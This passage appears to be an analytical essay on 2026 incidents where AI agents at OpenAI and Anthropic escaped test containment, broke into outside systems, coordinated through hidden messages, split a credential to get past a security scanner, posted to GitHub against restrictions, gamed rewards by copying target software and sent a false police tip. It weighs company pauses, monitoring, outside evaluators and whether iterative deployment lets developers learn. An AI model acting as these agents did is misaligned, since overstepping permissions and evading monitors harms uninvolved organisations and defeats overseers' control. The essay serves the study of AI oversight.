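The three outsiders spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than a thousand full transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. That was too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

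Their investigation covered mainly the week of July 7 to 13. It did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove any information that was not public. METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and said that this concern affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. The investigators provided good evidence about what the agents did, but they could not say whether OpenAI had corrected the problem because nobody had asked them to look.

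### The first pause

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for doing a task well. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold.

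OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the breach, and the other was early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks with little help. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model because of such concerns. OpenAI might therefore have slowed down somewhat even if its agents had never attacked Hugging Face.

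OpenAI more strictly separated its research systems from one another and from the internet, and began testing those barriers continuously. It extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. If a serious alert comes in and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the work.

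OpenAI later decided that Astra did have the dangerous capabilities it had suspected. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. It had released Astra by September 11.

### What the second escape says about the first correction

On September 20, another OpenAI model got onto the internet during training and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

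Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the August improvements had been insufficient. That is clearly true of the barriers. OpenAI had written a safety case for the training run, a structured argument that it was safe to proceed. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the argument "assumed that the model could not access the live internet." A gap in the network restrictions made that assumption false.

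OpenAI's monitoring had improved a great deal between July and September. In July, agents were online for 11 days before a security alert led OpenAI to them. In September, the monitoring system flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing it three minutes later. The known harm was also much smaller. However, Kahn notes that the research group Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, and that OpenAI had not commented on the findings.

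Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown failed and that the training run continued for two and a half hours after the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown. If the alert belonged to the most serious category, as unauthorized internet access presumably would, OpenAI missed its own 30-minute deadline by about two hours.

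The first correction therefore did more than fix the original problem, because the new monitoring caught a fault nobody had anticipated. But the correction had not made escape unlikely. OpenAI also could not have learned much from the quiet weeks beforehand about whether its barriers worked, because most of its research had been paused or restricted for part of that time.

OpenAI was watching far more closely than in the spring, so a second reported escape does not necessarily mean that escapes were becoming more common.

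### The November measures

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets rules for three stages of a model's life: research, use by employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. These details come from a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. After the September escape, it added two independent layers of blocking, and it has its strongest models work together to look for ways out. It says it cannot yet rely on a model's good behavior alone to prevent harm during research.

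OpenAI's central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also stops the work automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. If this had worked in September, the model would have been online for about 16 minutes instead of 165, because detecting the problem would still have taken 15. But OpenAI already had an automatic shutdown in September, and it failed.

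The company also changed how it discloses incidents. Any employee can now propose that OpenAI publish one, and an internal safety group decides if people disagree, so the final decision stays with the company. The change addressed a real weakness in OpenAI's earlier disclosure practice. Kahn reports that since July OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some affecting American and Australian government websites. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes one that the company kept quiet about while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack.

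These are process changes published less than three weeks ago, so it is too early to call them a course correction. Safety cases are also still more of a goal than a firm requirement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, calls for structured safety documents before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues, but says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

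### Anthropic checks its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had asked the models to attack practice targets. A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to escape it.

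The first review missed some of the records. SecurityWeek reports that in August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026. The company had therefore failed to notice a real break-in by one of its models for about seven months, and found it only because outsiders had asked for records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that all four cases involved the same testing partner and that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation.

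Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets online, and blocks the action before it takes effect. Anthropic also searched its recent evaluations and found other badly configured tests that models had exploited, but no further break-ins to outside systems.

That work targeted models that reached the internet when they should not have, but the next problems mostly involved models misusing access to real websites. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had submitted a sensitive form or worked around restrictions on data, some of them involving American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It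 informed the White House and each agency involved.

Fortune identified one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police filtered it out as spam, but called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable."

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is restraint, and it has a drawback, because a company that tests a model offline learns less about how the model behaves online. Anthropic imposed the restriction about three months after the false tip, and after two earlier rounds of disclosures about models attacking real systems.

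### Letting outsiders in

Both companies have since given outside evaluators more access. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

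In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, four organizations that study AI models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

If METR had been inside OpenAI in May, it might have heard about the agents' messages from one team and asked another team about them. Evaluators who stay for months can also check whether a promised change happened, which METR could not do in its six-day investigation.

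The comparison with bank examiners leaves out their main source of power, which is the government's ability to fine a bank or restrict its business. Even with that power behind it, Citigroup's supervisor criticized the bank's trading controls for three years without getting the most important one fixed. METR can publish, which may embarrass a company, but it can't stop a training run. It also depends on the companies' goodwill for access, and after the July investigation it acknowledged that this can influence what it writes.

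### The people who left

Some employees did not think the companies were doing enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Coxon said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, responded that he personally put the risk of extinction within ten years at above 10 percent, but judged that current models posed little risk.

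David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken." According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged people who put safety first to leave the leading companies.

Robinson was in a good position to know how OpenAI handled safety concerns, so his criticism deserves some weight. But people who resign over safety are more likely to speak publicly than satisfied colleagues who stay. The resignations are also weak evidence about the November measures, which OpenAI published afterwards. If many people follow Bengio's advice, the companies will have fewer employees likely to raise concerns about the next ambiguous warning.

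### Learning, or getting used to it?

| Warning | Main response | Kind of response | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Microsoft withdrew it | Restraint | Under 1 day |
| Bing chatbot, 2023 | Limit on length of conversations | Specific fix, soon relaxed | 10 days from launch |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI withdrew it | Specific fix | 3 days |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Tests for sycophancy | Probably a course correction | Promised within about a week |
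| Unauthorized agent activity at OpenAI, from May 2026 | Repairs to one internal service | Specific fix, which failed | About 6 weeks |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Pause in some training | Restraint, for 2 weeks | Days to weeks |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Stronger barriers and wider monitoring | Process change, too recent to judge | About 4 weeks |
| Second OpenAI escape, September 2026 | Pause in training and evaluation | Restraint, for 11 days | Hours to days |
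| Second OpenAI escape, September 2026 | Extra blocking | Process change, too recent to judge | Under 2 months |
| Break-ins by Anthropic's models, from January 2026 | Automatic blocking of escapes | Process change, too recent to judge | More than 6 months |
| Claude's actions on real websites, 2026 | No live internet in internal evaluations | Restraint, too recent to judge | About 3 months from the false tip |

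These changes can be read as evidence that the companies are learning. OpenAI gave up weeks of work on its most valuable models and says the new security requirements caused great cost and delay. Anthropic searched for failures that nobody outside the company had noticed and published them. Each round of changes was also broader than the one before. Knight and Citigroup, by contrast, fixed one trading system at a time until a much larger error occurred.

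Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, are more pessimistic. They argue that four pressures came before the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and that all four now affect AI companies:

- Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who want to slow down have to prove that there is a danger.
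- Each release that ends well makes the next one seem safer than it is.
- Information about risks stays with the team that discovered it.
- The organizations that are supposed to provide oversight depend on the companies they oversee.

On this account, a company can follow every safety procedure and still drift toward disaster, because warnings come to count as acceptable under the procedures themselves. Pausing and publishing reports would not rule this out.

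The events of 2026 fit parts of the argument well. OpenAI's May observations stayed with one team, and the evaluators' access depends on the companies' consent. Competitive pressure is also strong. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals, but that agreement might be difficult. Around the same time, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. After the second pause began, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes."

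But Barkett and colleagues chose three cases that ended in disaster, and they acknowledge that these cases show how normalization works, not how often it ends in failure. They also concede that companies revising their policies and losing safety researchers could be learning under difficult conditions, and that AI companies understand their risks better than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

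The paper proposes a way to tell whether a company is learning or normalizing failure. A company that is learning would change its safety policies after getting new information about safety, and mostly make them stricter, while one that is normalizing failure would loosen them after competitors act. By that standard, OpenAI's changes between August and November 2026 look like learning, since they tightened the rules after two escapes and evidence of a model's dangerous abilities. But a clause OpenAI added to its main safety policy in April 2025 points the other way, because it lets the company relax some requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

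A few months of changes provide too little data for a reliable result. The test also covers only what companies write, so it could miss a problem like the one in September, when OpenAI's written safety case was sound except for an assumption that turned out to be false.

Another sign of normalization would be companies continuing to report incidents but no longer finding them surprising. On July 20, the day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which described how a different model had misbehaved in new ways during limited use by employees. The company had paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored some access. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi praised the pause and the openness but added, "We have become numb to all this." He complained that people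 now expect models to break their instructions and respond only when this causes a practical problem.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Planning for pauses may make it easier for a company to order one when needed. But the company may also come to treat an escape as a routine interruption, especially if it decides for itself when it is confident enough to continue.

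## Can releasing AI in steps reveal problems in time to fix them?

Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases AI in steps and expects to find many problems only after they appear, so it also expects more pauses. The policy works only if developers learn quickly from small failures, and developers of older technologies often did not.

### The case for going step by step

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* set out the company's case for releasing AI in steps. OpenAI wanted a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, so that people and governments had time to adapt and the company could learn from weaker systems while the stakes were fairly low. It said planning everything in advance was hard because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It also said it would significantly change its plans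 if the dangers of releasing models began to outweigh the benefits.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (current version March 2025), OpenAI bases its case for releasing AI in steps on how it expects AI to progress. If AI leapt suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, developers would learn little about dangerous systems from today's, and the safest course would be to treat every model as more dangerous than it looked. OpenAI says it initially withheld its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 for this reason. It now expects continuous progress, in which each system resembles the next, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

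Deployment can be more limited than a public launch. OpenAI says it might restrict a risky model to trusted users, or release only the tools the model developed.

OpenAI's best recent example is from 2026, when it gave its own employees limited use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model was supposed to post the results of one experiment only to the company's internal chat, but the experiment's public instructions said to post them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its restrictions and posted them there. On another task, a security scanner blocked it from using a credential, so it split the credential into two pieces that the scanner would not recognize. OpenAI had not seen such failures in its existing tests. It turned them into new tests and found that models with better results on these also behaved more safely in real use.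 It also replayed some of the original situations with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehavior and missed only minor cases.

Some people outside OpenAI also defend releasing AI in steps, though not always the way OpenAI does it. Miles Brundage, who used to lead its policy research, argues that the release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI published a small version first and larger ones later. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that he objects to the company now treating that caution as a product of outdated thinking. According to Fortune (2025), he also thinks the 2025 post subtly favors releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Brundage therefore disagrees with OpenAI about how big the steps should be and who has to prove what before each one.

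Other defenders say there is no realistic alternative. If making AI safe requires experience with its real use, a pause until it is safe might never end.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, changing it is easy, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One example is the C function that the Morris worm exploited in 1988. It would have been easy to remove when few programs used it, but the standards committee didn't remove it until 2011.

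Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can easily correct if they turn out to be harmful. Iterative deployment is arguably an attempt to do this, since developers learn about a system's harms while it still has few users.

However, each release also makes the next correction harder. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, for example, because customers were attached to it, despite its history of flattering people. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is impossible to reverse because anyone can keep a copy. OpenAI also couldn't fully undo the long-running model's unauthorized post on GitHub. It closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen the technique described there, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it, including one produced by a rival company's AI model. The technique was harmless, but a dangerous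 one would have been just as hard to take back.

The dilemma is less severe if a company starts with a few closely watched users, because it can cut off their access with little disruption. But a small group will miss problems that only millions of users would run into.

### What has to go right

Iterative deployment prevents a disaster only if all of the following are true:

- Small failures happen before large ones.
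- Somebody notices them.
- The developer traces them to their cause.
- The developer corrects the cause before the next step.
- The small failures resemble the large one closely enough that correcting them helps to prevent it.

The events of 2026 support the first assumption, since AI agents broke into several organizations' systems without doing catastrophic damage. Pessimists doubt this will continue. They think the range of ability in which an AI system can frighten people but not succeed may be narrow, and that a system in that range might realize it should wait. Optimists reply that companies replace their models often, so a model with aims of its own might try something clumsy before its makers retrain it. They add that abilities are uneven, so a model that is excellent at hacking may misjudge the other things it would need to do.

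OpenAI's agents don't settle this argument, because most of them wrote out their plans in reasoning that OpenAI could read later. We have much less evidence about how a system that deliberately concealed its aims would fail.

The failures were easier to notice than to understand. The agents left their first message for one another on May 12, according to OpenAI, and the alert that exposed them came 68 days later, on July 19. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a missed chance on June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using their improvised message board to move through the network, but decided that the test didn't need to stop.

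OpenAI could also have detected the attack in time. It later found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was already monitoring much of its other work this way, but not those tests.

### Can developers find the cause?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of advanced AI, doubt that AI companies can learn from failures the way engineers do. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they contrast AI companies with NASA, which investigated the fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967. NASA traced the fire to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and found that pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made it worse. Six of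 the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI model misbehaves, the company just retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, because nobody understands the inside of a model well enough to find the cause.

In its 2026 investigation, OpenAI identified four patterns behind the Hugging Face attack, including persistence on apparently impossible tasks and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded the wrong behavior. One agent, which was supposed to recreate a piece of software, broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI thinks the agents' unauthorized messages resulted from training models to work in teams.

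These findings suggest specific remedies, such as rewarding a model for reporting that a task is impossible. But they describe what the models learned to do without explaining how the models work inside, and OpenAI says only that the faulty rewards "may have contributed." The supplement is right that this falls short of NASA's diagnosis.

A developer can sometimes prevent harm without knowing what caused the problem, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading. Cutting off a model's internet access works no matter why the model tries to use it. Such measures are less useful after release, when people want the model to have access to real systems.

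### Do small failures resemble large ones?

Knight Capital fixed the cause of one trading error and then lost far more to a different fault. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a worse version of this problem with AI. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It* that a clumsy failure must come from a fairly weak system, so people may draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to create a pandemic, companies might say they urgently needed to build more capable AI to defend against the next one.

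Corrections could also hide the problem. If developers remove every kind of misbehavior they can see, the only kinds left may be those a model conceals. In its 2025 post, OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Failures in current models probably resemble those in future models most closely when they are failures of containment. If a model gets through a gap in a network's defenses, its developer has a reason to close that gap, whatever the model's aims were. A failure like sycophancy comes from what training rewards, so developers may learn less from it about a future model trained differently.

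### What five warnings are worth

Suppose that five incidents happen before a disaster, and that each has a chance q of leading to a lasting correction. If the incidents are independent, the chance that none of them does is:

(1 − q)⁵

If each warning has a 20 percent chance of causing lasting change (q = 0.2), the chance that five warnings cause none is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

A developer doesn't have to be especially careless for q to be this low. If it notices 60 percent of incidents, finds the cause of 60 percent of those, and corrects 60 percent of those causes in time, then q is:

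0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.22

For comparison, seven of 17 well-known warnings in older technologies (41 percent) led to a course correction. That share probably overestimates q because forgotten warnings are not counted.

The calculation also assumes that the fifth incident gets as much attention as the first. If people get used to incidents instead, q falls. The last column of this table shows what happens if it halves each time, from 20 percent to 10, then 5, and so on:

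| Number of incidents | Chance of no lasting correction, if q stays at 20% | Chance of no lasting correction, if q halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 66% |
| 10 | 11% | 65% |
| 20 | 1% | 65% |

If q, the chance that an incident prompts a correction, stays constant, enough incidents will almost certainly produce one. But q can fall as a developer comes to treat failures as normal. If it starts at 20 percent and halves with each incident, later incidents add almost nothing, and even an endless series would leave a 65 percent chance of no correction.

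But q could also rise if evidence accumulates and convinces more people. If it started at 10 percent and rose ten points with each incident, it would reach 50 percent by the fifth, and the chance of no correction after all five would be only 15 percent. So in this calculation, whether AI companies are learning or getting used to failure matters more than the number of warnings they get.

The question of resemblance sets a different limit. Say there is a 50 percent chance that none of the small failures has anything important in common with the large one. Even with q steady at 20 percent, the chance that five incidents produce no useful correction is then:

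0.5 + (0.5 × 0.33) = 66 percent

More incidents can't bring that below 50 percent, because in half of the cases every correction addresses the wrong problem.

Modest improvements at each stage can make a large difference. If a developer raised its success rates for noticing, tracing and correcting from 60 to 80 percent, q would rise from 0.22 to 0.51. The chance of getting through five incidents without a lasting correction would fall from 30 percent to about 3. (Both figures leave out the problem of resemblance.)

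### How many releases fit into one correction?

Speed matters too, because a correction that arrives three releases late has left three models unprotected. Google DeepMind has recently set a very fast pace. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts Neon, released on November 18, as the company's fourth model in seven weeks. Microsoft took about three years after the Code Red worm to require its new security practices. Three years is 156 weeks, so the number of releases in that time, at Google DeepMind's pace, would be:

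156 × 4 / 7 = 89

The result depends on whether we measure the pace by counting releases or the gaps between them. Four releases have only three gaps, and using the gaps gives 67 instead. Either way, the correction would come far too late.

Other corrections were much faster. GitHub took 12 weeks to cancel the credentials that the Shai-Hulud worm had exploited, enough time for about seven releases. OpenAI took about four weeks after the Hugging Face attack to strengthen its barriers and widen its monitoring, enough time for roughly two releases. Waymo began installing its fix for the towed-truck collisions after nine days, before the next release would have been due.

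Counting releases also exaggerates the problem, since many new models differ only slightly from the last. For example, Neon scored one point higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' main index. A better measure would be how much more dangerous the models become while a correction is under way, but nobody has a reliable scale for that. A company can also give itself more time to make a correction by holding back its next model, as OpenAI did with Astra.

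The two calculations also ignore specific fixes, which take days and may be enough when the fault is simple. They treat each company separately, although one company's incident can prompt another to look for similar problems, as OpenAI's disclosure did at Anthropic. And a single lasting correction may not be enough to prevent a disaster. The results are useful for comparing assumptions, but they aren't estimates of the actual risk.

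### The July incident did not need a public release

The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, so public use did not reveal the danger behind it. OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible. The company also discovered the long-running model's misbehavior internally.

These cases support learning in steps but weaken the argument that developers must release models to the public to learn. If internal use can reveal serious problems, a developer could learn a lot before its customers face any of the risk. But some problems become clear only after a public release, as GPT-4o's flattery did.

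The attack also showed that internal testing can hurt outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in an OpenAI experiment. Rules that take effect only when a company releases a model would therefore start too late. As recently as May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied the company's process for assessing catastrophic risks to released models, but to internally used models only in some cases, where the concern was that they might evade oversight. The safeguards OpenAI announced in November begin at the research stage.

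### Would a clear warning change anything?

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run for AI. The pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, but governments had not agreed to ban gain-of-function research on dangerous pathogens, even though few scientists did it and little money depended on it. Soares thought governments were even less likely to coordinate after a warning about AI, because AI has far more money behind it and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

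One reader objected that COVID-19 is a single example, and that governments had acted forcefully after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and before the Y2K computer bug could do much harm. A British reader had found it fairly easy to influence policy during the pandemic. Another reader defended Soares, arguing that AI is a much harder problem than any of these, so a response as good as the one to Y2K would not be enough.

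One reader asked whether a restriction on gain-of-function research within the next year would change Soares's estimate. The US government took longer than that, but it has since suspended funding for dangerous experiments of this kind and announced a ban on funding them, which makes his example weaker than it was in 2022. However, neither measure is the worldwide ban he had in mind, and the suspension came more than five years after the pandemic began. In five years, a company working at Google DeepMind's recent pace would release about 150 models.

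Another reader suggested that a warning might persuade AI companies to slow down even if government policy didn't change, which could give safety researchers a couple more years. OpenAI's response in 2026 was partly what this reader hoped for, but its two pauses lasted 25 days in total, and the delays to Astra and to its largest training run added only weeks or months.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also wants to halt work on more powerful general AI, concluded in 2026 that an adequate warning may never come. They considered several possible disasters and found a reason each might fail as a warning. For example, investigators might be unable to prove that AI had helped to cause a pandemic, and a cyberattack on a power grid might lead governments to spend more on AI for defense. This is a reasonable objection to waiting for a disaster, but MIRI's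 standard was demanding, because the event had to lead governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. A developer can improve its containment after an event that wouldn't persuade governments to do that.

People also disagree about what a convincing warning would look like. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests catching a capable model subverting its security in a way that only makes sense if it is misaligned and trying to escape. OpenAI's agents met part of this standard in July when they got around security measures. But they did it to cheat on a test, so anyone who wanted to could describe the episode as an extreme case of cheating.

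OpenAI described it as a warning about loss of control, which is evidence against the view that developers will always explain such events away. In the 2022 discussion, a reader cited a prediction market that gave only a 7 percent chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the danger more seriously by 2028. That estimate now looks too low, though much depends on the market's definition of "more seriously."

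### Deciding in advance

People on both sides of this debate recommend preparing a response before the next warning. A company that has already decided what it will do is less likely to panic, or to find reasons for carrying on. Kingdon's account of policy windows implies that governments should prepare in advance too.

A prepared response may not fit the event that triggers it. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of the invasion of Iraq, in which a group with an existing plan used the September 11 attacks to carry it out, although the attacks had little to do with Iraq. The supplement uses this example to argue that people who want to halt AI should be ready for a crisis. The example is also a good reason to specify in advance which events should lead to which response.

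Thresholds can lead to restraint before anything goes wrong. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, safeguards must be in place during development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

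Thresholds have at least two weaknesses. First, they cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. This framework mainly measures what a model can do, but the July attack also depended on what the models were inclined to do. Second, the company that sets a threshold can change it. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company was already rewriting the document in August 2026, and most of it dated from 2023. Revising outdated rules is sensible, but doing so just as a model reaches the highest level makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the rules still bind the company.

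Safety cases address Brundage's concern about who has to prove what, because the developer must argue that the next step is safe before taking it. They also make incidents more informative. When a model reached the internet in September, OpenAI could identify the false assumption in its written argument. But a safety case can't cover a danger its writers haven't imagined, and OpenAI expects each new level of ability to bring complexity that is hard to foresee. Developers would still have to learn some things from experience, so safety cases and thresholds work better as limits on iterative deployment than as replacements for it.

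These limits depend on companies being willing to wait. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the 2023 plan to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence that it meant its promise. But Axios noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that Anthropic thought its own safeguards made a similar pause unnecessary.

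Leading companies now prefer to talk about "pacing" AI development, and have signed a joint letter about it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls for companies to act together and for governments to change the incentives that push companies to hurry. It also recommends that governments adopt basic safeguards now and strengthen them with experience. That would be better than waiting for perfect rules, but governments are usually slower than companies to correct their mistakes. If a lasting correction takes 12 weeks, a developer that wants to apply the lessons of one model to the next has to leave at least 12 weeks between them. Few companies will do that while their rivals release a new model every two weeks.
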